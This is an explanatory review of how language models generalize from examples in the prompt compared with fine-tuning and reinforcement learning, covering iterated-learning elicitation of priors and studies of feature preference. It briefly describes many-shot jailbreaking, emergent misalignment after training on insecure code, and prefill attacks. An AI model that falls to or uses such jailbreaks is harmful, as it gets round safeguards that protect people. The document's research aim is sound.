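# In-context priors and the inductive biases of gradient training in language models

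## The two kinds of bias and why they can differ

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It can learn a new task from examples in two ways. If the examples are in the prompt, the network continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Training the network on the examples does change the weights. Examples rarely specify a task completely, so in both cases the model has to generalize beyond them. How it does so depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Measuring this bias through the prompt takes little compute because it needs no training run. But developers rely heavily on training to shape the models they release, and the bias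 a model shows when prompted with examples may differ from the bias it shows after training on them.

### An underspecified task

Suppose every red object in a labelled set is round and has the label A, and every blue object is square and has the label B. Given a red square, a learner that goes by colour answers A and a learner that goes by shape answers B. Nothing in the set favours either answer. Data like these are underspecified, meaning they fit two or more rules that disagree on new inputs. The red square is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs from which the learner picked up the behaviour.

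Bayes' rule makes the problem exact. Write the learner's leaning as a prior, a probability distribution over rules before any data: 0.7 on "colour fixes the label" and 0.3 on "shape fixes the label". After some examples, the probability of each rule is

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The colour rule gives a red round object the label A with probability 1, and so does the shape rule. After n such examples the odds of colour against shape are therefore

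(1/1)ⁿ × 0.7/0.3 = 7/3

whether n is two or two million. Allowing for mistakes in the labels makes no difference. If one label in twenty is wrong, each example contributes a factor of 0.95/0.95, which is still 1. The learner gives the red square the label A with probability of about 0.7, and the prior alone has settled that.

A single red square with the label B would change the picture. With the same error rate it multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, and the probability of the colour rule falls from 70 per cent to about 11. So this prior is weak, in the sense that one telling example overturns it, and it still fixes the answer for as long as no telling example arrives. (The sum assumes that whoever picked the objects did so without regard to the rule. A learner that suspected a teacher of choosing them on purpose could read more into the set.)

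Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, created the same ambiguity with ordinary text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 sixteen labelled reviews in which every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant, then tested it on reviews where the two features conflicted, such as praise for a restaurant. They measured bias as the share of these conflicting cases in which the model's label agreed with a given feature, so 0.5 means no strong bias either way. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment over topic. Most people would probably have done the same, which is part of why it is tempting to build on results like this.

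### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well takes considerable skill. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, a network needs the method of long multiplication.

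In-context learning is adapting to examples in the prompt without changing the weights. For the coloured objects, the prompt would list twenty objects with their labels and end with "red square", and the network would compute the next token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model's weights on example prompts paired with the desired responses. Here, each object becomes a prompt and its label the response. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50 per cent and 0.01 when it is 99 per cent. Once a model has reached a low loss by using shape, further training on these data will do almost nothing to make it use colour. At test time, the prompt contains only the red square.

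In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the model would write a label and receive a point if it was right. One common variant, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average, so training reinforces an answer only if it scores above that average. Unlike SFT, RL never shows the model the right answer, so the model has to produce that answer itself before training can reinforce it.

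Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison suggests one reason the two might generalize differently. In in-context learning, the network has all the examples available when it processes the question and can use whichever are relevant. Fine-tuning has to turn the examples into weight changes before the question is asked. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, cite a well-known case. Models fine-tuned on a statement of the form "B's mother is A" fail when asked who A's son is, yet models readily answer such reversed questions when the statement is in the prompt.

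### Three biases under one name

People use "the inductive bias of language models" to refer to at least three biases without distinguishing them, though each belongs to a different learner.

Gradient descent has a bias during pretraining. Many settings of the weights would predict the training text about equally well, and gradient descent ends up at one of them. A popular idea is that it favors simple solutions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes this idea precise for models trained on mixtures of tasks by describing pretraining as a process that weighs candidate solutions by their loss and complexity.

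The trained network has its own bias, the in-context prior, which is the prior that a model with fixed weights appears to use when it extrapolates from examples in its context. The network contains no table of probabilities for colour and shape, so researchers infer the prior from its answers, assuming that in-context learning works roughly like Bayesian inference.

A training process biased toward simple networks need not produce a network whose in-context predictions favor simple rules. If every puzzle in a training corpus has a convoluted answer, the simplest network that predicts the corpus well will assign higher probability to convoluted answers. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) accordingly treats it as an open question whether in-context learning has the kind of simplicity bias attributed to pretraining.

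The gradient-training bias is the preference among rules that shows when further training with SFT or RL changes the weights of a pretrained model. The algorithm may be the same as in pretraining, but the network already has representations of colour, shape and much else, and a small adjustment to one of these will often lower the loss sooner than building something new. This bias also depends on choices that have no counterpart in a prompt, such as the size of the weight updates and the number of passes over the data. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) set up a matched comparison and had to choose several such settings for fine-tuning, while in-context learning had no explicit ones.

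Even the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary starting conditions of a training run, can affect how a network generalizes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train small networks to steer through a maze to a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Of 100 agents that differed only in their seed, most chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

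Their explanation is that the networks receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, yellow appears in both the red and green channels, and each agent came to rely on one channel more or less by accident. This explanation is only partly supported, because in a simplified version of the maze, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. These agents also started from random weights and took pixels as input, so they provide little direct evidence about pretrained language models. They do show a weakness in the example of the red square, because the experimenter chose colour and shape as the possible rules and a trained network may be using a different one.

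The three biases are easy to confuse partly because they are causally linked. Pretraining produces the in-context prior, and further training then alters it. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 models predict values of unknown numerical functions from examples in the prompt, and estimated how smooth a function the models seemed to expect. When they then trained the models on smooth functions, both SFT and RL moved the in-context predictions towards smoothness. Their measure tends to make any learner look as if it expects rough functions, as they found by testing it on learners known to expect smooth ones, so the movement is better established than the starting point. A prior measured before such training may no longer describe the model afterwards.

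### From in-context priors to trained behaviour

Keeping these biases apart matters for an inference that is attractive and seldom written out in full:

1. Researchers measure a model's in-context prior and find it humanlike.
2. The model's training generalizes by that same prior.
3. Therefore the trained model will behave in humanlike ways off-distribution.

The measurement of in-context priors has empirical support. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) had GPT-4 make chains of guesses, each based on data generated from the previous guess, a method psychologists use to elicit people's priors. GPT-4's priors about the strength of causes, the bias of coins, and everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times resembled human priors. For causes and coins, Zhu and Griffiths compared the results by eye because the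 human data were available only as plots. They also state that they study in-context learning as opposed to learning in the weights, and they do not extend their findings from one to the other.

The doubtful step is the assumption that training generalizes by the in-context prior. The best-developed case for something like it comes from Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, which gives it a distribution over how the AI assistant in a dialogue might behave. *The persona selection model* treats later training as an update of this distribution. If training rewards response y to prompt x, hypotheses on which the assistant would say y gain weight and the others lose it. Text in the prompt conditions the same distribution further. If this is right, training examples and examples in the prompt are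 the same kind of evidence, weighed against a common prior, and the assumption more or less follows.

Marks and colleagues also have evidence from inside the networks. Certain patterns of activity correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and both training data and in-context examples can turn these patterns up or down. They conclude that we can regard the shifts made by training as conditioning. The finding shows that the two routes share machinery, but not that a given set of examples moves it equally far, or even in the same direction, by both routes. The inference needs at least the direction to match. They say they are unsure how complete their account is. A shorter companion page, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, also raises the worry that systems with longer and more intensive post-training (the stages after pretraining, including SFT and RL) will be less persona-like.

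Qiu, Cloud and Roger tried to use one mode as a stand-in for the other in *Training model to predict its own generalization*. They call in-context learning "generally a bad approximator" of SFT off-distribution, although they note that people often think of it as an approximation. One reason they give is that emergent misalignment, where learning from harmful examples in one narrow domain leads to broadly harmful behaviour, appears after SFT but not in context.

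Suppose a model's in-context prior assigns 0.7 to colour, while its gradient-training bias, written as a prior, assigns it 0.2. The model classifies every training object correctly in both modes. A developer who had tested it only through the prompt would expect the fine-tuned model to call the red square A, but it would most likely call it B. The conclusion of the inference could still be true, since a trained model might turn out humanlike for some other reason, but the measured prior would have given no grounds for expecting it.

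One question is whether the two biases correlate, so that across many tasks the rule a model favours in context tends to be the rule it favours after training. Ghosh and colleagues tested a form of this by teaching open models artificial languages both in context and through training, then correlating the probabilities that each mode gave to strings. The probabilities were similar while the models had only partly learned the language in both modes, and became less similar as proficiency rose. The answer may therefore depend on how much data the model has had, and a match found with a handful of examples is weak evidence that the biases will still match after a long training run.

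A correlation coefficient also can't be used to determine which bias governs what a model does in a given situation. The biases might agree on ninety-five tasks in a hundred and differ on the five where a mistake is dangerous. They might also hardly correlate, and a deployed model with a long prompt might still follow its in-context prior. A deployed assistant's behavior depends on both its trained weights and its context, and the context sometimes overrides the training. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, a prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gets a model to comply with requests that it would normally refuse.

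## Measuring the prior a model shows in context

Researchers have to infer an in-context prior from a model's answers, but a single answer is a poor guide because it also reflects the examples in the prompt. After ten coin flips, for instance, an estimate of the coin's bias depends mostly on the flips and very little on the prior. Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed, and they addressed it with iterated learning. In this method, each answer becomes the data for the next question, until the initial data no longer affect the answers.

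### How iterated learning recovers a prior

An iterated-learning chain repeats four steps:

1. A learner sees some data.
2. The learner picks a rule that could have produced them.
3. The rule generates new data.
4. The next learner sees only the new data and goes back to step 2.

In iterated learning, the next learner can be the same person as the last. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2008) used a participant's response on one trial to build the stimuli that either the same participant or a different one saw next (*Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method for identifying inductive biases*). With a language model, the next learner is the same network with a new prompt.

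Zhu and Griffiths trace the main result to a 2007 analysis by Griffiths and Michael Kalish. Suppose all the learners share a prior P(h) over rules h and agree on P(d | h), the probability of data d under each rule. Suppose each learner also picks its rule by sampling from its posterior, so it picks a rule with posterior probability 0.7 70% of the time. Then the share of rounds in which learners pick each rule settles at that rule's prior probability.

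The first half of the proof is that the prior reproduces itself. Take a round in which the current rule is distributed according to the prior. The data it generates have probability P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h), summed over rules. The next learner therefore picks rule h′ with probability

Σ P(d) P(h′ | d) = Σ P(d | h′) P(h′) = P(h′)

where the sums run over all possible data sets. The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the data sets under h′ add up to 1.

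It remains to show that the starting point washes out. Suppose there are finitely many rules and every move from one rule to another has some chance of happening. For each rule, take the smallest probability of moving to it from anywhere, and call the sum of these minimums ε. Each round then works like a lottery. With probability ε the next rule comes from a fixed draw that ignores the current rule, and only otherwise does the current rule have any influence. After t rounds, the chance that the starting rule still matters is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. A chain that starts from the prior stays there, so every other chain must end up there too. (Continuous quantities such as lifespans need a more technical version of the argument.)

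A small case shows the numbers. Rule A has a prior probability of 0.8 and rule B has 0.2. The data are a single observation, 1 or 0. Rule A produces a 1 with probability 0.7, and rule B with probability 0.3. A learner who sees a 1 gives A a probability of 0.56/0.62, about 0.903. A learner who sees a 0 gives it 0.24/0.38, about 0.632. The probability that a learner with rule A is followed by another with rule A is

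0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 ≈ 0.822

and the probability of moving from B to A is

0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 ≈ 0.713

If s is the long-run share of A, then s = 0.822s + 0.713(1 − s), which gives s = 0.8. The chain approaches this share quickly because ε is 0.713 + 0.178 = 0.891, so the influence of the starting rule falls by a factor of about nine each round. A chain that begins at B has rule A with probability 0.713 after one round, 0.791 after two and 0.799 after three. The 0.8 can be observed only in how often A appears over the chain, not in any single answer.

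### Chains of people

In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had participants reproduce a stimulus from memory and gave each reproduction to the next participant. He concluded that the reproductions drifted towards the participants' biases. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) applied this method to function learning, in which people learn how one continuous variable depends on another. Each participant took a test after training, and the answers became the next participant's training data. *Transmitting functions*, Dallinger's guide to a software version of such experiments, says that the knowledge passed down the chain reverted over time to the learners' prior beliefs.

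*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) collects the main findings from other experiments that indicate what those beliefs are. People learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and they find repeating functions hard. Outside the range of the examples, they favour straight lines with positive slopes and small offsets, and they tend to guess too low for linear functions.

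The same researchers found a similar bias in the problems a language model writes. They had one generate about 10,000 small, everyday prediction problems, such as predicting weight from calories consumed. About 75 per cent of the resulting functions were linear, mostly with positive slopes and offsets near zero. They then trained a second network on these problems. It made smaller errors on rising lines than on falling ones (a mean squared error of 0.53 against 0.93) and, like people, guessed too low outside the range. Pretraining text could therefore plausibly give a model humanlike expectations about functions, but this evidence about in-context priors is indirect because the network that resembled people was not the language model.

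### Chains of GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths used the chain to measure a language model's prior. In their lifespan task, the prompt gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. If GPT-4 answered 80, a random number generator picked an age between 1 and 80 for the next prompt. Each task had 100 chains of 12 rounds, and the answers in the final round served as the sample from the prior. They set GPT-4's temperature to 1, so that it drew each token with the probability it had computed, because the theory assumes that learners sample their answers.

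GPT-4 did only the second step of each round, the inference. Zhu and Griffiths generated the data from a formula they had chosen, so the method also assumes that GPT-4's inferences are based on the same formula. In the example of rules A and B, suppose the learner treats the observation as right 70 per cent of the time, while the experimenter generates data that are right 90 per cent of the time. The chain settles at about 0.84 for A instead of 0.8. A mismatch of this size changes the result only slightly, but the chain's output would not reveal it.

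The most detailed task concerned causes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had it switched on with the protein. It then predicted the numbers for 100 new fragments. These answers give two strengths between 0 and 1, one for background causes (w₀) and one for the protein (w₁). When the protein promotes the gene, the gene is on with probability

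1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

which is the chance that at least one of the causes works. The chains settled after seven rounds for proteins that promote the gene and after eight for proteins that suppress it.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the elicited prior could predict GPT-4's answers to new causal questions with other sample sizes. They put three priors into the same Bayesian model: the elicited one, a flat one that treats all strengths as equally likely, and one from the psychological literature that favours a single strong cause. For promoting causes, the Bayesian model's predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 with the elicited prior and 0.85 with the flat one. For suppressing causes, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the flat prior had a slightly smaller typical error. The elicited prior therefore carries some information, but the flat prior did almost as well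 on promoting causes, which made up half of the questions. This test is stronger evidence about the method than the resemblance to human plots, because it could have failed in a measurable way.

The coin task is harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100, and its prediction set the bias of the next coin. By the last round most of the coins had a bias near 0 or 1, as in comparable human chains. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that favours extreme coins. But a learner with no prior assumptions about coins would produce the same pattern if it repeated the proportion it had just seen. Once all ten flips came up heads, the bias would stay at 1. If such a chain started with a fair coin and p is the probability of heads, the expected value of p(1 − p), which is 0 for a two-headed coin, would fall by a tenth each round, from 0.25 to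 about 0.07 after twelve rounds. A Bayesian can describe the copying as a prior, but a developer would learn little from it about the model's assumptions about coins.

For everyday quantities, the most common values in GPT-4's chains matched those in human chains, but the full distributions sometimes differed, especially for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate these reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's guesses were more accurate. A model trained on more history than most people have read will sometimes have priors that are more accurate than theirs and therefore less humanlike.

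Twelve rounds may also be too few for some tasks. The estimated time to convergence was two rounds for lifespans but eleven for the total earnings of films. Chains move slowly when each round's data nearly determine the answer. In the example of A and B, if the observation were right 99 per cent of the time, a chain that began at B would have a 42 per cent chance of being at A after twelve rounds, while the prior probability of A is 80 per cent.

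### Smooth and rough functions

A second way to find a prior is to write down several candidates and ask which best explains the model's answers. Akata and colleagues did this for numerical functions with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, given the distance δ between them. Two of the kernels in the study, with their length scale set to 1, are

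Matérn ½: exp(−δ)
Squared exponential: exp(−δ²/2)

At a distance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.905 under the first and 0.995 under the second. Functions drawn from the first are jagged everywhere, while those drawn from the second are very smooth. A longer length scale stretches out either kind, so values stay correlated over greater distances.

The researchers drew functions from both kernels and added a little noise. They gave Qwen-3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 input-output pairs in a prompt and had them predict the output for one more input. The models' errors were generally close to those of a Gaussian process that knew the right kernel. They were also well below the expected error of a learner that returns the output of the nearest input it has seen, so the models were doing more than copying the nearest example.

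To infer a model's preferred kernel, Akata and colleagues gave the same pairs to a Gaussian process with a candidate kernel. It returns a normal distribution for the next output, with mean μ and variance σ². The model's answer ŷ then gets the score

log p(ŷ) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (ŷ − μ)²/(2σ²)

and the kernel with the highest average score is the presumed prior. For functions of one variable, the roughest kernel won for all three models. People favour smooth functions, so this looks like a clear departure from human expectations.

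This may not be a real preference for rough functions. Rough kernels give the next value a larger variance, σ², so the formula penalizes a miss of the same size less. Even learners known to expect smooth functions therefore appear to prefer rough ones on this measure. The researchers corrected for this by replacing σ² with σ² + τ², where τ² is an extra variance estimated from all the predictions and shared by all the kernels. After the correction, smoother kernels explained the models' answers better for some data. The preference for short length scales, which also make functions less predictable, remained. So the conclusion about whether the models share the human preference for smoothness depends partly on the variance term in the scoring rule.

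With three or four input variables, the smooth kernel scored best even without the correction. Akata and colleagues suggest that the models' prior adapts to the number of dimensions, but the size of the scores may have a simpler explanation. With four variables, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged about −0.88 per prediction under the roughest kernel and −0.75 under the smoothest. A guess exactly at the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 scores −0.92. Answers near the mean would get scores like these just because of the distribution's width, and the narrower distribution would give the higher score.

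The researchers then trained the models on smooth functions of one variable, drawn from the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8. They used SFT and, separately, RL with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with a reward that increased as the model's answer got closer to the true value. Both methods updated only a small set of added weights. The table gives average scores under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps. Less negative scores mean a better fit.

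| Model | Test functions | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| Qwen-3 14B | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| Qwen-3 14B | Rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

RL improved the fit in every row. SFT improved it only for the smaller model on smooth functions, and made the larger model's fit slightly worse even on the kind of function it had trained on, though the paper's table lists that decline as a gain. If SFT had simply given the models a smooth prior, their answers would have moved closer to the smooth kernel's on both smooth and rough functions. Akata and colleagues think that SFT made the models memorize their training data, while RL taught them something more general.

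Part of the apparent shift may come from less noisy predictions. Any reduction in error raises the score more when σ² is small, and σ² is smallest for smooth kernels, so a model that only became less erratic would appear to have moved towards smoothness. A few bad answers can also change the scores a lot. At the researchers' assumed noise variance of 0.001, missing by 1 lowers the score by 500 points. When they repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B, its scores rose under all the kernels, which they attribute to less noisy predictions. The difference between SFT and RL is harder to explain this way, since both methods trained on functions from the same kernel but had opposite effects on functions not used in training.

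### Sampling from the posterior

The convergence proof fails if learners do not sample from their posterior. With rules A and B, a learner that always picks the more probable rule picks A whatever it sees, because A's posterior probability is 0.903 after a 1 and 0.632 after a 0. The chain then shows A in every round, and an observer would infer a prior of 1 instead of 0.8. A language model can fail to sample from its posterior even at a temperature of 1. It samples from its distribution over tokens, but if asked for one best prediction, it may put most of that distribution on something like the posterior average.

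Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested the Bayesian assumption more directly. They wanted priors for linear models that predict medical outcomes, such as heart disease, from a weighted sum of a patient's measurements. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to behave like such a model and predict outputs for random inputs, without giving it any examples. They fitted weights to its predictions, repeated this many times, and treated the distribution of the fitted weights as the in-context prior. They then added 25 real cases to the prompt and extracted a posterior in the same way. If GPT-3.5-turbo was applying Bayes' rule, this posterior should match the one calculated from the extracted prior and the same 25 cases.

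The two posteriors agreed for a diabetes data set and disagreed for heart disease. For breast cancer and hypothyroidism, GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions stopped being linear once the prompt contained real cases, so there was no reliable posterior to compare. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old and fairly weak model, and imitating a linear formula without writing out the steps is demanding. Capstick and colleagues expect newer models to do it better. Their results still show that agreement on one data set does not justify the Bayesian interpretation on another.

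### Stated priors and used priors

Asking a model for its prior directly would take far less computation than running a chain, but models sometimes don't give a usable answer. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 when superhuman AI would arrive, the responses were mostly apologies and vague ranges, while their chains settled on a median of 2042. Capstick and colleagues did get direct answers when they asked for a mean and standard deviation for each weight in medical models. They used 100 rewordings of the task and combined the answers into one distribution.

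The stated priors differed from the ones GPT-3.5-turbo used in context. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum distance), the gap ranged from 0.15 for hypothyroidism to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The in-context priors were often centred near zero, as if the model had little information about which measurements mattered. The stated priors were more informative, and Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has knowledge it fails to use when it makes predictions itself. A model's stated prior is thus weak evidence about its in-context prior, and observing how the model extrapolates is a better way to measure it.

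### One prior or many

The prior in the proof is a single fixed distribution, but an older experiment suggests that a model's leaning depends heavily on how the prompt presents the task. Si and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the ambiguous film and restaurant reviews, also tried to push it towards one feature or the other. In one test, the labels on pairs of sentences could reflect either whether the second sentence followed from the first or whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. When the labels were "0" and "1", the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 went by the type of text in 28.7 per cent of cases where the two features conflicted. When the labels named the types of text, the figure rose to 95.5 per cent.

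One can defend the Bayesian account by treating label words as evidence about what the questioner wants, but this defence is less able to explain another of their results. To favour the less natural feature, the researchers replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that only this feature could explain. If one label in twenty is wrong, each such example should shift the odds by a factor of 19, and all eight by a factor of about 17 billion, which is enough to overwhelm any ordinary prior. Yet agreement with the intended feature, averaged over tasks and features, rose only from about 31 per cent to 52. With written explanations after each example, which used one fixed template per answer, agreement reached 64 per cent. The model may have struggled to detect features such as word overlap, or it may have followed rules that the experimenters had not considered. In either case, a prior over two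 rules describes the model poorly.

On sentence pairs, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version relied on meaning. The two models, now mainly of historical interest, also differed in pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

Later studies have only partly dealt with wording. Zhu and Griffiths repeated their causal chains with stories about pencils, allergy medicines, dogs and psychics, and the results resembled human priors each time. But each new story changed the subject as well as the words, so a good match shows that the model adapts sensibly to content, not that phrasing has no effect. In the function study, Akata and colleagues told the models that they were number predictors when there was one input variable and function approximators when there were more, so part of the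 change between one variable and two could come from the prompt. Capstick and colleagues averaged over many rewordings, a sensible precaution that the other studies lack.

The leaning can also change abruptly during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of the open model OLMo3-32B on another underspecified task. They gave the model a list of arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that broke the pattern. After 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, for example, a model that continues the count answers 68 − 60 with 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo3-32B got 81 per cent of the test questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

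The model's scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so it had not lost the ability to subtract. A single further training step barely changed the behaviour, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which dominates. In a small trial, they chose pretraining data to favour one or the other, and the behaviour stabilized in the direction they intended.

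This finding means that a model's in-context prior can depend on when training happened to stop, and that a measurement on one checkpoint may not hold for the next. A finished model's prior does not change from day to day, since its weights are fixed. The leaning also does not carry over reliably between similar tasks. When Wen and colleagues reversed the labels in two collections of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints between the scores on the two was only 0.43. Larger models were more consistent.

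Checkpoints also differ in how they respond to fine-tuning. After the same training on insecure computer code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely. Wen and colleagues used their prompt-based tests to pick one checkpoint that generalized well and one that generalized badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the good one scored 36.3 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 29.8 per cent for the other. After general training, it scored 53 per cent, against 21 per cent, for robustness to attacks in which someone else writes the opening words of the model's reply. These results are evidence that behaviour in context can predict the effects of training. But they come mainly from comparing two hand-picked checkpoints, with a few others around them, and both outcomes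 are broad measures of quality. They do not show that a model which favours a particular rule in context will favour that rule after training.

### The weights stay fixed

An in-context prior is a property of a model with fixed weights, and Zhu and Griffiths chose that setting deliberately. Earlier machine learning work had iterated the training of the weights, and networks trained on other networks' outputs can gradually forget rare events, a failure known as model collapse. A chain of prompts avoids this because it involves no training, but it therefore cannot show which rule gradient descent would favour on the same examples.

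The proof does not depend on how the learner learns, so each learner could be a fine-tuning run that starts from the same original weights. If such runs behaved like samples from a posterior, the chain would converge to the bias of gradient training. Measuring a single prior this way would take 1,200 training runs at the scale of Zhu and Griffiths's experiments, which used 100 chains of 12 rounds.

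## Measuring what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning prefer

Researchers usually measure the bias of gradient training by training a model on examples in which two features predict the label equally well, then testing it on inputs where the features predict different labels. This takes fewer resources than an iterated-learning chain. Si and colleagues ran the same kind of test by putting reviews in a prompt instead of training the model on them.

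With two yes-or-no features, a learner has more than two possible rules. In the coloured-objects example, the training set does not determine the answer for red squares or blue circles. A learner could go by colour, go by shape, answer A only when an object is both red and round, or answer A whenever it is either. A test on red squares alone would not distinguish a learner that goes by shape from one that requires both features, since both answer B.

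### Surface and linguistic features

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the design to RoBERTa, an early language model that learned to fill in missing words. They paired each of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the", to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so memorizing the templates would not help.

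Their bias score is the correlation between the model's answers on conflicting sentences and the labels the linguistic rule gives. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. A model that guesses would score 0, and so would one that requires both features, because it would give every conflicting sentence the same label.

A model can't prefer a feature that it can't detect, so the researchers also fine-tuned each model on every feature alone and excluded the combinations of model and feature that failed. They tested twelve models that they had pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, along with the public RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in all. Most models could detect most features even after little pretraining, but learning to rely on the linguistic ones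 took far more text. Only the public RoBERTa chose the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still often went by the surface feature.

The size of the bias also depended on the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of a linguistic feature, but they strongly favoured title case over linguistic features.

Warstadt and colleagues tested how strongly the models preferred surface features by replacing a small share of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. The models with 1 billion words of pretraining switched to the linguistic rule when this share was between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. Those with 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 per cent, and those with 1 million never fully switched.

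These figures can rank models by the strength of their bias, but they don't give a Bayesian prior probability for a rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1 per cent is ten sentences, and a Bayesian with an ordinary prior would need only a few of them to settle on a rule. But gradient descent minimizes an average loss, in which those ten sentences have a thousandth of the weight, and a network may also memorize them as exceptions.

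### Features that are easy to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature would win. Their hypothesis was that fine-tuned models rely on features that are easy to extract from the pretrained model. They measured this with a description length, in bits:

1. Divide labelled examples of one feature into successively longer blocks.
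2. Train a classifier on the blocks so far and have it predict the labels in the next block.
3. Charge −log₂ p for each label, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct one.
4. Add up the charges.

Encoding a correct label takes one bit if the classifier assigned it probability 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if it assigned 0.99. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a short description length. The researchers compared a target feature t, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature s, which tends to occur with t. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is above 1 when the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

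The researchers built 20 pairs of features around English grammar. In one pair, the target was subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature was sentence length. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the researchers varied the share that had the spurious feature without the target from 0 to 50 per cent. They recorded the smallest share at which a model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.99. Models needed a smaller share when the target was easier to extract. The rank correlation between the ratio and the required share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to use the target even without any such sentences.

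Of these models, GPT-2 is the most similar to current language models because it predicts the next token, and it had the weakest correlation. The grammar tests contained no sentences with the target feature alone, because these were hard to generate. A model that required both features would therefore have passed, so the recorded share is not always the point at which a model adopted the target feature alone.

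The classifiers in step 2 update all of the pretrained model's weights, so extractability is itself a result of fine-tuning, on one feature at a time. This matters for the comparison with in-context learning, because extractability's success as a predictor shows that simple fine-tuning runs help to predict a more complicated one, but is little evidence about whether a prompt would do so. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown that extractability causes the model's preference. That would require changing how extractable a feature is and observing whether the preference changes too.

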